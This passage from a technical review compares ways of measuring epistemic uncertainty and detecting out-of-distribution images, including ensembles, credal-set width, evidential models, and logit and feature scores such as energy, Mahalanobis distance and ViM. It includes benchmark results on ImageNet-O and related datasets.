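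Kirsch offers a possible explanation. Kirsch sorted 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups, averaged the predictions within each group and measured the disagreement between the groups. As the groups grew from one network to twelve, their disagreement about images of house numbers shrank and the AUROC declined somewhat. The disagreement is expected to shrink because the averages of larger groups move toward the same limit. The lost disagreement is now within the groups, since the total mutual information is the part between the groups plus the average part within them.

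Kirsch suggests that one wide network may behave like a group of networks because its layers average over many units. To test this, Kirsch extracted ten smaller networks from a single wide one by selecting different subsets of its weights. Their mutual information was close to that of ten separately trained wide networks, but the entropy of their averaged prediction detected outliers less well than the intact network's entropy. Kirsch acknowledges that the shrinking disagreement may have other explanations.

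The effect occurs in language models as well as image classifiers. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reports that disagreement between language models falls in proportion to N^−γ, where N is the number of parameters and γ is between about 0.08 and 0.20. Models with ten times as many parameters thus disagree about 17% to 37% less. The part of epistemic uncertainty that an ensemble cannot detect falls even faster, so the ensemble captures a growing share of the epistemic uncertainty that remains.

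Less disagreement between models does not necessarily make detection worse. When Kirsch widened the networks trained on handwritten digits, mutual information fell for both digits and clothing, but the AUROC improved slightly. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) compares a deep ensemble with another kind of ensemble that had less mutual information overall. The second ensemble's mutual information was 3.4 times as high on outliers as on ordinary images, compared with 3.2 times for the deep ensemble, and the two detected outliers almost equally well.

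Young raises a more basic objection, that the disagreement in a deep ensemble reflects the training procedure instead of missing knowledge. In one of Young's examples, the models fit the training data exactly, and their disagreement is noise left over from the random initial weights. Doubling one training setting quadruples the disagreement, although the data stay the same. This is a serious problem for anyone who needs the true amount of uncertainty. It matters less for detection, because the error in this example multiplies the disagreement on every input by the same factor, which leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged.

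*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) is more favorable to ensembles. It reports that randomness in training appears to cause most of the epistemic uncertainty, and that ensembles capture that part. This finding does not refute Young, because the paper counts variation from the training procedure as epistemic uncertainty by definition.

It is also unclear whether an ensemble's advantage comes from disagreement between its members or from better predictions. *probly* (2026) reports that deep ensembles clearly beat a single ResNet-50 at detecting outliers to ImageNet. But *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) found that differences between an ensemble's members contribute little to its uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar data, and that one larger network can match the ensemble. Both findings can be true, because an ensemble may beat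 one of its members without beating a larger network. In Schweighofer and colleagues' ensemble of different-sized networks, the largest member had 66.3 million weights, three times as many as the reference model, so some of the ensemble's lead over the reference model's entropy may come from size instead of disagreement.

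## Sets of probabilities and the width of a credal set

Each model in an ensemble must assign every class an exact probability, even when there is no basis for one. A network can instead predict a set of distributions for an image, and a larger set indicates greater epistemic uncertainty.

Manchingal and colleagues explain the idea with a murder that has three suspects, Peter, John and Mary. A witness saw a man, but there is a 20% chance that the witness was drunk. The testimony gives 0.8 of support to "Peter or John" but no information about how to divide it between them, and an ordinary probability distribution needs a number for each man. Splitting the 0.8 evenly gives the same distribution as strong evidence that the two men are equally likely to be guilty, so the distribution alone does not show whether there is such evidence or whether the split is unknown.

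### Mass, belief and width

A mass function m solves this by giving weight to sets of classes as well as to single classes. The masses are never negative and add up to one. Mass on {Peter, John} supports "one of these two" without favoring either. Several other quantities follow from the masses:

- The belief in a set A is the total mass of A and all its subsets, Bel(A) = Σ m(B) over B ⊆ A. It is the lowest probability that the evidence allows for A.
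- The credal set contains every probability distribution that gives each set A at least the probability Bel(A).
- The highest probability that the credal set allows for a class is the total mass of all sets that contain the class.
- The pignistic probability shares the mass of each set equally among its members, BetP(c) = Σ m(A)/|A| over the sets A that contain c. It is the center of mass of the credal set, and it provides a single distribution for making decisions.
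- The width is the gap between the highest and lowest probability of the predicted class, which is the class with the highest pignistic probability.

Manchingal and colleagues illustrate this with three classes and the masses m({c1}) = 0.5, m({c3}) = 0.1 and m({c1, c2}) = 0.4. The 0.4 on the pair contributes 0.2 to the pignistic probability of each member:

| Class | Lowest probability | Pignistic probability | Highest probability |
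|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| c2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| c3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The predicted class is c1, so the width is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The pignistic probabilities have an entropy of 0.80 nats.

If the masses were 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on the three single classes, the pignistic probabilities and the entropy would stay the same, but the credal set would shrink to a single distribution with a width of zero. Two predictions with the same entropy can therefore have different widths.

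Width is also limited by confidence. It equals the mass on sets that contain the predicted class together with at least one other class. At least half of this mass goes to the other classes when the pignistic formula divides it, so if the predicted class has the pignistic probability p, then

width ≤ 2(1 − p)

The width can be at most 0.12 at p = 0.94 and at most 0.02 at p = 0.99. Like entropy, width is always small when the prediction is very confident.

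### The random-set network

The random-set network of Manchingal and colleagues predicts a belief for each set of classes. A thousand classes have 2^1000 possible sets, far too many for a network to handle, so the researchers select a small number before training:

1. They run the training images through an ordinary ResNet-50 and collect the features.
2. They compress each feature to three numbers with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar items close together.
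3. They fit a normal distribution to each class and draw the ellipsoid that contains 95% of it.
4. They rank sets of classes by overlap, meaning the volume that all the ellipsoids in a set share divided by the total volume they cover. They start with pairs and stop when larger sets no longer change the top of the list.

The ImageNet model has 4,000 outputs, one for each of the 1,000 single classes and one for each of the 3,000 sets with the most overlap. Selecting the sets took about an hour.

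Each output passes through a sigmoid function, which turns it into a number between 0 and 1 without regard to the other outputs. During training, the target is 1 for every set that contains the correct class and 0 for every other set. The loss has three parts:

L = L_BCE + α M_r + β M_s

L_BCE is the binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no questions, averaged over all sets. M_r penalizes negative masses, and M_s penalizes masses that add up to more than one. Both α and β are 0.001.

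After training, the researchers compute the masses from the predicted beliefs by subtraction. For a pair of classes, m({a, b}) = Bel({a, b}) − Bel({a}) − Bel({b}). If the results do not form a valid mass function, they set negative masses to zero and assign any missing mass to the set of all classes. They then calculate the pignistic probabilities, the entropy and the width.

The network needs only one pass per image. On CIFAR-10 it took 1.91 milliseconds, the same as a plain network. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 79.92%, slightly higher than the plain network's.

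### Widths on ImageNet and ImageNet-O

Width separated the smaller data sets fairly well. The average width was 0.007 on CIFAR-10, 0.260 on SVHN (house numbers) and 0.587 on Intel Image (scenes). It was only 0.072 on CIFAR-100, whose pictures look more like those of CIFAR-10.

Manchingal and colleagues tested width on ImageNet-O with two networks, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. For comparison, the table repeats the transformer's entropies from earlier, in bits. The last column divides the difference between the two averages by the typical standard deviation, so that scores on different scales can be compared:

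| Network and score | ImageNet | ImageNet-O | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, width | 0.238 ± 0.266 | 0.272 ± 0.275 | 0.13 |
| ViT-B/16, width | 0.108 ± 0.193 | 0.195 ± 0.246 | 0.39 |
| ViT-B/16, pignistic entropy | 2.740 ± 2.368 | 4.424 ± 2.574 | 0.68 |
| Plain ViT-B/16, softmax entropy | 2.344 ± 1.224 | 2.862 ± 1.588 | 0.37 |

The results reported by Manchingal and colleagues do not support the claim in their introduction that width excels at separating ImageNet from ImageNet-O. In the appendix, they describe the ResNet-50 widths as "not too different", and the difference is only 0.13 standard deviations. The entropy of the same network's pignistic probabilities differed more, by 0.22 standard deviations, but still gave an AUROC of only 60.38%.

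The introduction cites the better results, from the transformer, whose average width is 80% higher on the outliers than on ordinary images. But the widths vary a lot within each set, and measured in standard deviations, the difference is about the same as for the softmax entropy of a plain transformer. Pignistic entropy does clearly better than either. The evidence therefore favors the random-set network over the plain one, with pignistic entropy rather than width as the score.

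The appendix also compares the transformer's results with those of the Bayesian and ensemble models, all of which used ResNet-50. Both the network and the method differ, so we cannot tell from this comparison whether the method caused the improvement. Manchingal and colleagues give no AUROC for width. Widths are far from normally distributed, with many close to zero, so the averages are only a rough guide to how well width would rank the images.

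Manchingal and colleagues consider it an advantage that width depends less on confidence than entropy does. In a later thesis, Manchingal finds that entropy closely follows confidence, while non-specificity, a measure that rises with the size of the credal set, hardly does. This weaker dependence could help if width contained information about outliers that confidence lacks. But a score that is unrelated to confidence may still be poor at detecting outliers, and on ImageNet-O, entropy, which follows confidence more closely, separated the images better.

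### Why nothing in training makes the width large

Every training image has targets with zero width, because each image has exactly one correct class. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and horse, and the only larger set is {cat, dog}. For a photograph of a cat, the targets are 1 for cat, 0 for dog, 0 for horse and 1 for the pair. The mass on the pair is then 1 − 1 − 0 = 0, so all the mass is on cat and the width is zero.

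The same holds for ambiguous images. Suppose that 60% of the images that look a certain way are cats and 40% are dogs. The cross-entropy for each set is lowest when the output equals the share of images whose label is in the set, so the best outputs are 0.6 for cat, 0.4 for dog and 1 for the pair. The mass on the pair is again 1 − 0.6 − 0.4 = 0, and the two penalties are also zero for these outputs. A network that fitted its training distribution perfectly would therefore predict ordinary probabilities, with a width of zero for every image from that distribution.

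In practice, the credal set is wide when the network's beliefs in single classes do not add up to its belief in a set containing them. If it gives the pair {cat, dog} a belief of 0.9 but cat only 0.3 and dog only 0.2, the remaining 0.4 becomes the mass of the pair. If all the beliefs are low, the missing mass goes to the set of all classes. Both could easily happen with an unfamiliar image, which would explain why width works on the smaller data sets. But this width is a side effect, much like the flat predictions that plain networks often give for outliers.

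The side effect disappears when the network misclassifies an image with high confidence. If it assigns {triceratops} a belief of 0.98 for an image of a T. rex, at most 0.02 of the mass is left for larger sets, so the width cannot exceed 0.02.

Two examples from Manchingal and colleagues, both using distorted handwritten digits, show where width works as a measure of uncertainty and where it fails. A plain network labeled a rotated 8 as a 6 with 99.95% confidence, while the random-set network put much of its mass on sets such as {6, 8} and {1, 8, 9}. The random-set network correctly chose 8, with a pignistic probability of 0.498 and a width of 0.582 (reported as 0.482 elsewhere in the paper).

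The plain network also labeled a rotated 1 as a 2, with almost 100% confidence. This time the random-set network put a mass of 0.556 on 1, 0.423 on 2 and only 0.020 on {1, 9}. The entropy is about 0.73 nats, which a detector could pick up, but the width is just 0.02. The network's raw belief in {1} was 0.924, much higher than the final mass, although the two should be equal for a single class. The network probably also had a high belief in {2}, which made the mass on {1, 2} negative, and the correction then removed it. Beliefs that are too high for several classes at once therefore add nothing to the width, even though they are just as inconsistent as beliefs that are too low.

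The choice of sets matters too. On CIFAR-10, Manchingal and colleagues compared 20 selected sets with all 1,024 possible ones. They conclude that the selected sets work better, and these did give a higher AUROC on SVHN (94.9% compared with 93.4%). However, width seems to separate the two datasets better when all the sets are used. The average width then rose from 0.048 on CIFAR-10 to 0.408 on SVHN, a difference of about 3.1 standard deviations, compared with 1.1 for the selected sets.

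Using every possible set of classes is impossible for ImageNet, so the model uses 3,000 selected sets that group classes with similar features. If an outlier looks partly like a banana and partly like a triceratops, there is probably no set combining those two classes to which the model can assign mass.

The network could be trained to produce a large width by showing it sample outliers, with a target of 0 for every set except the set of all classes. An output that matched this target exactly would have a width of 1. But this again requires guessing what future outliers will look like, and the most useful samples would be images that the network currently misclassifies with confidence.

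### Credal sets from several networks

A credal set can also be built from an ensemble. *probly*, a Python package of methods for measuring uncertainty, includes several ways to do this. The credal wrapper finds the lowest and highest probability that any of ten networks gives each class, and its set contains every distribution within these limits. Credal ensembling includes only mixtures of the ten predictions, so its set is smaller.

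For both, the package measures epistemic uncertainty as the difference between the highest and lowest entropies in the set. In the example with c1, c2 and c3, the credal set runs from (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), with an entropy of 0.94 nats, to (0.9, 0, 0.1), with an entropy of 0.33 nats. The score is about 0.62 nats, whereas the width is 0.4.

This score depends on the most extreme predictions, while mutual information averages over all of them. If nine networks predict (0.95, 0.05) and one predicts (0.5, 0.5), the mutual information is only 0.07 nats, but the credal score is 0.49. The credal score would still be 0.49 if five networks made each prediction. A single network that differs from the rest can therefore reveal an outlier, but it can also cause a false alarm. Like mutual information, the credal score misses an outlier if every network makes the same prediction for it.

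In November 2026 the package's developers published a comparison of more than 20 methods. The ID data were ImageNet images, and every method used a ResNet-50. The near outliers came from SSB-hard, which contains ImageNet-21K classes that resemble the known ones, and NINCO, the hand-inspected set from *In or Out?*. The far outliers were wildlife photographs from iNaturalist and close-ups of textures. These are some of the average AUROCs over three runs:

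| Method | Near outliers | Far outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Single network with temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Deep ensemble, mutual information | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 |
| Credal ensembling | 0.800 | 0.825 |
| Credal relative likelihood | 0.806 | 0.827 |
| Credal interval network | 0.754 | 0.755 |
| Efficient credal prediction | 0.644 | 0.678 |
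| Evidential deep learning | 0.735 | 0.743 |
| Posterior network | 0.547 | 0.564 |

The cleanest comparison is between the deep ensemble and the credal wrapper, because the wrapper reuses the ensemble's ten networks without further training and changes only the score. The credal score is modestly but consistently better, by 1.7 points on near outliers and 0.8 points on far ones. On CIFAR-10, the gains were 1.7 and 2.4 points, respectively.

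Credal relative likelihood, which had the best result on near outliers, also trains several networks but makes them more different by giving each a strong initial bias toward a different class. The two weakest credal methods use only one network, and both did worse than the plain single network. The interval network predicts a range for each class directly, and efficient credal prediction calculates limits around an already trained network. How a method arrives at its credal set evidently matters most, and having several distinct networks helps.

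Temperature scaling is a useful baseline because it is simple. It divides all the logits by one constant, fitted on held-out ID images. This alone beat the deep ensemble on near outliers and achieved more than half of the ensemble's gain on far ones.

The comparison shows that credal scores can work well on ImageNet outliers that nobody selected based on a classifier's confidence. It includes neither ImageNet-O nor the random-set network, and it does not show how much of the advantage would remain after adversarial filtering.

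The *probly* developers also tested whether credal sets contain the true probabilities, which they estimated from the spread of labels that several people gave each image. With credal ensembling, the set contained the estimate for 3% of microscope images of mouse bone, 27% of a small set of MRI scans and 23% of artificial pictures of colored shapes. Credal relative likelihood reached 83% on the MRI scans, but only with intervals that covered on average about two thirds of the range from 0 to 1. The mouse bone images had about 15 labels each, so the estimates are imprecise, and even a good credal set would sometimes miss them. Still, most of these sets are clearly too narrow to be taken literally as the range of plausible probabilities, though they can be useful for ranking images.

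### Evidential models

Evidential models are designed to get the same information from one network by predicting a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over class probabilities. It has one parameter α_k for each class, and the average prediction for class k is α_k divided by the sum of all the parameters. Larger parameters mean more evidence and a narrower spread around this average. The usual measure of ignorance is the vacuity, K / Σ α_k, where K is the number of classes. With three classes, the parameters (1, 1, 1) have a vacuity of 1, and (28, 1, 1) have a vacuity of 0.1.

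Evidential deep learning, as implemented in *probly*, sets α_k to one plus the exponential of the class's logit. A single very high logit therefore produces much evidence and low vacuity, so this method is likely to miss the same confidently misread images that MSP misses. The posterior network instead estimates how common an image's features are among the training images of each class, so an image with rare features should receive little evidence for any class.

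Both methods did worse than a plain single network in the ImageNet comparison, and the posterior network was barely better than chance. This may be partly because the setup compressed each image to 16 numbers before estimating how common it was in each of 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-10, the posterior network scored 0.837 on near outliers and 0.887 on far ones, much closer to the plain network's 0.872 and 0.912. A related method, the natural posterior network, scored only 0.256 on near outliers and 0.220 on far ones, which means it usually ranked ordinary images as stranger than outliers.

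The developers regard these results as further support for earlier criticism of evidential models. According to Manchingal and colleagues, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) found that common loss functions for these models do not ensure that epistemic uncertainty shrinks with more data. Manchingal and colleagues add that some evidential models need sample outliers during training, which may not be available and do not protect against every other kind of outlier.

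The loss used for evidential deep learning is the expected squared error of the class probabilities, which equals the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance around it. For a given average, more evidence always reduces the variance and therefore the loss, even if the training set contains few similar images. A penalty that favors a uniform Dirichlet distribution counteracts this, but the training data do not determine how strong it should be. In *probly*, its final weight is 1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for ImageNet. The model's estimate of its own ignorance therefore depends partly on a weight that users choose.

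## Scores from logits and features

Entropy, mutual information and credal set width are all calculated from predicted probabilities or beliefs, which a classifier computes last. Each earlier stage can contain information that the next one discards, so many detectors use the logits or features instead. Logits and features matter most for outliers that the classifier labels confidently, because the probabilities for these outliers look just like those for ordinary images.

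### What softmax discards

Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, because adding the same number to all of them multiplies every exponential by a factor that then cancels. A classifier could therefore produce the logits 14, 11 and 10 for a cat and 4, 1 and 0 for a teapot, and the probabilities would be identical. Two simple scores can still separate the images. The maximum logit is the raw score of the top class, and a low value suggests an outlier. The energy combines all the logits, and a high value suggests an outlier:

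E = −ln Σ_c exp(z_c)

| Logits | MSP | Entropy | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 11, 10 (cat) | 0.936 | 0.27 | 14 | −14.07 |
| 4, 1, 0 (teapot) | 0.936 | 0.27 | 4 | −4.07 |

In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020), a network trained on CIFAR-10 had an MSP of 1.0 on an in-distribution image and 0.99 on an image of a house number, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Across six outlier datasets, replacing MSP with energy lowered the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC rose by only one point, to 91.9%, and AUROC fell on the house-number and texture datasets.

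The maximum logit and the energy sum to the natural log of the maximum softmax probability (MSP). When the MSP is at least 0.9, the maximum logit and the negative energy differ by at most 0.11, so the two scores usually rank images that the model classifies confidently in almost the same order.

Liu and colleagues also argue that energy reflects how common an input is in the training distribution. The cancellation above weakens this argument. The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so two networks could have the same loss on every image but entirely different energies. Training does push the correct class's logit above the others, so familiar images usually end up with a larger top logit. This tendency is useful, as is the tendency of many outliers to get flat predictions.

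### Logit scores on ImageNet-O

Hendrycks and colleagues originally found that the maximum logit did slightly worse than MSP on ImageNet-O, and later results are mixed. A 2022 study of ImageNet-O by Srivastava and colleagues provides little evidence about either logit score. They tested energy only on a network pretrained on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on TinyImageNet, a set of small ImageNet pictures, and they used some ImageNet-O images as sample outliers during training. Their AUROC of 70.35% is therefore not comparable with that of an ordinary ImageNet classifier.

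Srivastava and colleagues got their best AUROC on ImageNet-O, 82.18%, using ODIN on a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet-1K. ODIN divides the logits by a large constant and slightly alters the pixels to raise the top probability, then uses the new top probability as its confidence score. But they tuned the constant and the size of the alteration on ImageNet-O itself, so the result is probably too high.

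*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* compares logit scores on CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text. CLIP can classify ImageNet images without training on their labels, by comparing each image with a short description of every class and using the similarities as logits. With a ViT-B/16 image network and all 1,000 classes, the AUROC on ImageNet-O was 75.6% for energy, 77.9% for the maximum logit and 79.5% for a softmax score equivalent to MSP. CLIP's training images may well have included objects like the outliers, so these results are not comparable with those of networks trained only on ImageNet-1K.

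The paper's own score, LogitGap, reached 81.3%. It sorts the logits from highest to lowest and averages the gaps between the first and the next ones:

LogitGap = (1/(N − 1)) Σ (z_1 − z_j), for j from 2 to N

By default, N is a fifth of the number of classes. The paper criticizes softmax for ignoring the absolute size of the logits, but LogitGap also ignores their overall level, because adding a constant to every logit leaves the gaps unchanged. Since z_1 − z_j equals ln(p_1/p_j), the score can be computed from the softmax probabilities alone. The paper also observes that the average logit is often similar for ID images and outliers. On CLIP, then, the main weakness of MSP seems to be how it weights the smaller probabilities, and the level that softmax discards matters less. The results of *GEN* on ImageNet-O are consistent with this.

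### Information that never reaches the logits

The last layer of a network can discard much more information than softmax does. BiT, a modified ResNet, turns a feature of 2,048 numbers into 1,000 logits, so the feature can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without affecting any logit. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which researchers altered images drastically but confined the change in the features to such directions. The classifier remained confident even though the images no longer looked like any known class.

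A ViT-B/16 feature has 768 numbers, fewer than the number of classes, so the logits can retain all of its information, but MSP reduces them to a single number. Shin and Kim (2026) point out in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that, at any given feature, a small change in 767 of the 768 directions barely changes the MSP.

A feature score can separate inputs that have the same logits. Suppose a toy classifier's feature has four numbers, where the first three are the logits for cat, dog and horse, and the fourth doesn't affect the prediction. The training cats have an average feature of (4, 1, 0, 0). A new cat has the feature (4, 1, 0, 0.2) and a teapot has (4, 1, 0, 2), so every score based on logits or probabilities is the same for both, but the teapot's feature is farther from the cat average.

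The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a feature h lies from the average feature μ_c of a class, relative to the normal variation in each direction:

d_c(h) = (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the training features around their class averages, shared by all classes. The anomaly score is the smallest distance to any class. If the fourth number in the toy example has a standard deviation of 0.5 and varies independently of the others, the distance is 0.2²/0.5² = 0.16 for the cat and 2²/0.5² = 16 for the teapot. The score can therefore be high for a confidently labeled image if its features deviate in a direction where the training features hardly vary.

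The nearest-neighbor score in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) needs no such model of the features. It divides every feature by its length and measures the distance from the test image to the k-th nearest training image:

r_k = ‖h/‖h‖ − h_(k)/‖h_(k)‖‖

An outlier gets a high score if few training images have features that point in a similar direction, whatever label the classifier gives it. Computing the score requires storing training features and searching them for each new image.

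ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines features with logits. Wang and colleagues first find the principal space, the D directions that account for most of the size of the training features. The part of a feature outside this space is its residual, r. The score is

ViM = α‖r‖ − ln Σ_c exp(z_c)

The second term is the energy. The constant α is the average maximum logit of the training images divided by the average length of their residuals, which puts the two terms on a similar scale. The score ranks images the same way as the softmax probability of an extra class with logit α‖r‖. ViM can detect an out-of-distribution image that the classifier labels confidently if the image's feature has a large component that training images usually lack.

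In the toy example, the fourth number is the residual. With an average maximum logit of 4 and an average residual of 0.4, α is 10:

| Score | Cat | Teapot |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Energy | −4.07 | −4.07 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.16 | 16 |
| Distance to a training cat at (4, 1, 0, 0), after normalizing | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| ViM | −2.07 | 15.93 |

### Feature scores on ImageNet-O

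Srivastava and colleagues left out the Mahalanobis distance because processing the entire ImageNet training set took too much computation. Wang and colleagues estimated it from 200,000 random training images instead. They used only the final feature, because adding features from earlier layers, as the original method did, reduced BiT's average AUROC over four sets of outliers to 56%.

Their main tests used a BiT trained only on ImageNet-1K and a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21K and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. For comparison, the table includes BiT's results on OpenImage-O, a hand-checked set of outliers that nobody selected by confidence. All values are AUROCs:

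| Score | BiT, ImageNet-O | BiT, OpenImage-O | ViT-B/16, ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 57.12% | 84.16% | 81.86% |
| Maximum logit | 63.01% | 85.67% | 89.85% |
| Energy | 63.59% | 84.77% | 90.46% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 80.37% | 83.10% | 92.81% |
| Residual alone | 81.57% | 80.58% | 88.23% |
| ViM | 83.87% | 91.54% | 92.55% |

On BiT, the features help far more than the logits. The supplement to *GEN* lists an AUROC of 60.4% for entropy on BiT, so energy improves on entropy by about three points and ViM by more than 23. At the 95% threshold, MSP accepted 96.85% of the outliers, slightly more than random scores would. ViM accepted far fewer, but still 61.50%.

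The ViT results are harder to interpret because ViT's pretraining on ImageNet-21K probably included many of the outliers' classes. This could raise every result in the last column, including MSP's. BiT and RepVGG, convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet-1K, don't have this advantage. On RepVGG, the residual reached 75.11% on ImageNet-O, compared with 61.65% for MSP and 63.36% for energy.

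MSP scores 27 points lower on ImageNet-O than on OpenImage-O, while the residual scores one point higher. The filter removed outliers with a low MSP, and the residual apparently kept most of its usefulness because its size has little to do with MSP. In the earlier invented example, a second network whose scores were unrelated to the filter model's also lost nothing.

ImageNet-O therefore exaggerates the advantage of feature scores. The residual beats MSP by 24 points on ImageNet-O but trails it by almost four on OpenImage-O. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different images, but ViM is well ahead of MSP on both.

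### Why textures are easy and related classes are hard

The best score also depends on what the outliers show. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, list results for many existing detectors on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. These are some of the AUROCs:

| Score | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
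| MSP | 72.09% | 79.95% | 88.41% | 82.43% |
| Maximum logit | 72.51% | 80.41% | 91.17% | 88.39% |
| Energy | 72.08% | 79.70% | 90.63% | 88.70% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 48.50% | 62.38% | 63.67% | 89.80% |
| Nearest neighbor | 62.57% | 79.64% | 86.41% | 97.09% |
| ViM | 65.54% | 78.63% | 89.56% | 97.97% |

ViM is almost perfect on Textures, but it scores more than six points below MSP on SSB-hard, whose classes resemble the known ones. The Mahalanobis distance does worse than chance on SSB-hard.

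A close-up of striped cloth contains no whole object, so it probably activates the network's pattern detectors in combinations that photographs of objects rarely produce. This would put much of the feature outside the principal space. Wang and colleagues' measurements on BiT support this explanation. The average residual length was 8.16 for textures, compared with 5.16 for ImageNet-O, 5.04 for OpenImage-O and 4.65 for iNaturalist. ViM's advantage over other scores was smallest where the residuals were small, and two other methods beat it on iNaturalist.

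An unfamiliar breed of terrier, by contrast, has the ears, fur and posture of the known terriers, so its feature lies among theirs, with many close neighbors and a small residual. A new object's feature can be close to the training features, as with the dogs that Li and colleagues showed to a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks. MSP can still detect the terrier if the network splits the probability between two known breeds.

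No detector in Park and colleagues' comparison reached 75% on SSB-hard. ASH had the best average over five sets of outliers, 88.71%, but scored 72.89% on SSB-hard. ASH removes small values from the feature and simplifies the rest before the last layer computes the logits. Wang and colleagues warn that a method can easily do well on a set with a single theme, such as Textures, simply because it happens to suit that set.

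Results also depend on the network. On DeiT, a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet-1K, ViM had the highest average AUROC over Wang and colleagues' four sets of outliers, but it accepted 69.95% of outliers at the 95% threshold, more than the 66.43% for MSP.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict which scores suit a network from the geometry of its training features, without using any outliers. Scores based on class centers and boundaries did better when the features of each class clustered tightly and lined up with the class's weights. They fitted a predictor on one kind of convolutional network and used it to recommend a shortlist of detectors for another. The best detector on the shortlist closed 55% to 80% of the gap between the strongest single fixed choice and the best available detector. This comparison favors the shortlist because it counts only the best recommended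 detector, while a user would have to choose among the recommendations.

### When the length of a feature misleads

The Mahalanobis distance works well on some networks and badly on others that classify equally well. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compares two transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21K, with NINCO as outliers. A ViT-B/16 with 84.5% accuracy on ImageNet had an FPR95 of 31.3%, while a SwinV2-B with 87.1% accuracy had 58.2%.

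They trace the difference to the assumption that the features of every class follow a normal distribution with the same covariance matrix. If this were true, features of the same class would have nearly equal lengths in a space with about a thousand dimensions, with ‖h‖² close to ‖μ_c‖² plus the sum of the variances. The ViT roughly fits this, but SwinV2's feature lengths vary widely within and between classes. Images with short features consistently got small Mahalanobis distances, whether they were ordinary images or outliers. This also explains why the method often misses black or single-color pictures, which tend to produce weak activations and therefore short features.

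To correct this, Müller and Hein divide every feature by its length before estimating the class averages and the covariance matrix. Their measure of how much the class variances differ fell from 0.26 to 0.12 on SwinV2 and stayed at 0.05 on the ViT, which already fitted the assumption. The change improved detection consistently across 44 ImageNet models, and a ConvNeXtV2-L reached an FPR95 of 18.4% on NINCO.

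The relative Mahalanobis distance is an earlier remedy intended for outliers close to the known classes. It starts with the ordinary Mahalanobis distance and subtracts the distance to the center of a single normal distribution fitted to all the training features. On Park and colleagues' ResNet-50, this raised the AUROC on SSB-hard from 48.50% to 71.77%, about the same as MSP's, but lowered it on Textures from 89.80% to 86.08%.

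The length of a feature can help detect out-of-distribution inputs. When Park and colleagues divided each feature by its full length in a network trained on 200 ImageNet classes, the AUROC of energy fell from 87.51% to 64.92%, because short features normally lead to small logits and the division removes this clue. The AUROC of MSP changed by less than half a point.

Their own score, FOLD, uses a compromise. It divides the feature by ‖h‖^α, with α between 0 and 1, and then measures how sharply the term ln Σ exp(z_c) curves as the feature changes. Written out, this curvature is

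Σ_c p_c ‖w_c‖² − ‖Σ_c p_c w_c‖²

where w_c is the weight vector of class c. If the weight vectors have equal lengths and are evenly spread, the result gives the same ranking as collision entropy. FOLD is therefore close to an entropy score whose temperature depends on the length of the feature. If the prediction is still very confident after the division, the curvature is close to zero and the outlier looks ordinary.

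On the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, FOLD had an average AUROC of 85.74%, compared with 81.55% for MSP. Park and colleagues chose α using validation outliers. When they chose it using only ID images, FOLD's average was 84.38%, practically the same as the maximum logit's 84.33%. They did not test FOLD on ImageNet-O.

### Catching confident errors

Some recent methods check whether an image's feature is typical of the class that the network predicts. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *GHOST*, compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every number in the feature for each class, using only correctly classified training images. They then divide the maximum logit by the total deviation from the predicted class:

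GHOST = z_max / Σ_d (|h_d − μ_d| / σ_d)

A low score suggests an outlier. In one example, a network labeled an unfamiliar shark as a hammerhead, but its feature deviated from the hammerhead averages far more than a real hammerhead's did. Features can therefore be used to detect some outliers from closely related classes, although a single example does not show how many.

Shin and Kim address a related problem, ID images that a network misclassifies with high confidence. Their method, CANARY, looks for evidence that MSP does not already contain:

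1. It finds the 512 main directions among the features of correctly classified training images and keeps only the residual outside them.
2. It measures the distance from the new image's residual to the 100th nearest residual in the predicted class.
3. It converts this distance into s_r, the share of correctly classified validation images with a larger distance, and converts MSP into a similar percentile, s_m.
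4. It combines the two as w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r, where a low total suggests an error.

Suppose a network is more confident about an image than about 90% of the correctly classified validation images, but only 2% of those validation images have a larger residual distance. With w = 0.7, the image's total is −1.25, well below the −0.69 of an image in the middle of both rankings. With w = 0.95, its total is −0.30, so it ranks as safer than the middle image despite its large residual distance. Shin and Kim choose w on unaltered validation images, and the best values range from 0.70 on an EfficientNet-B4 to 0.95 on networks where MSP already works well.

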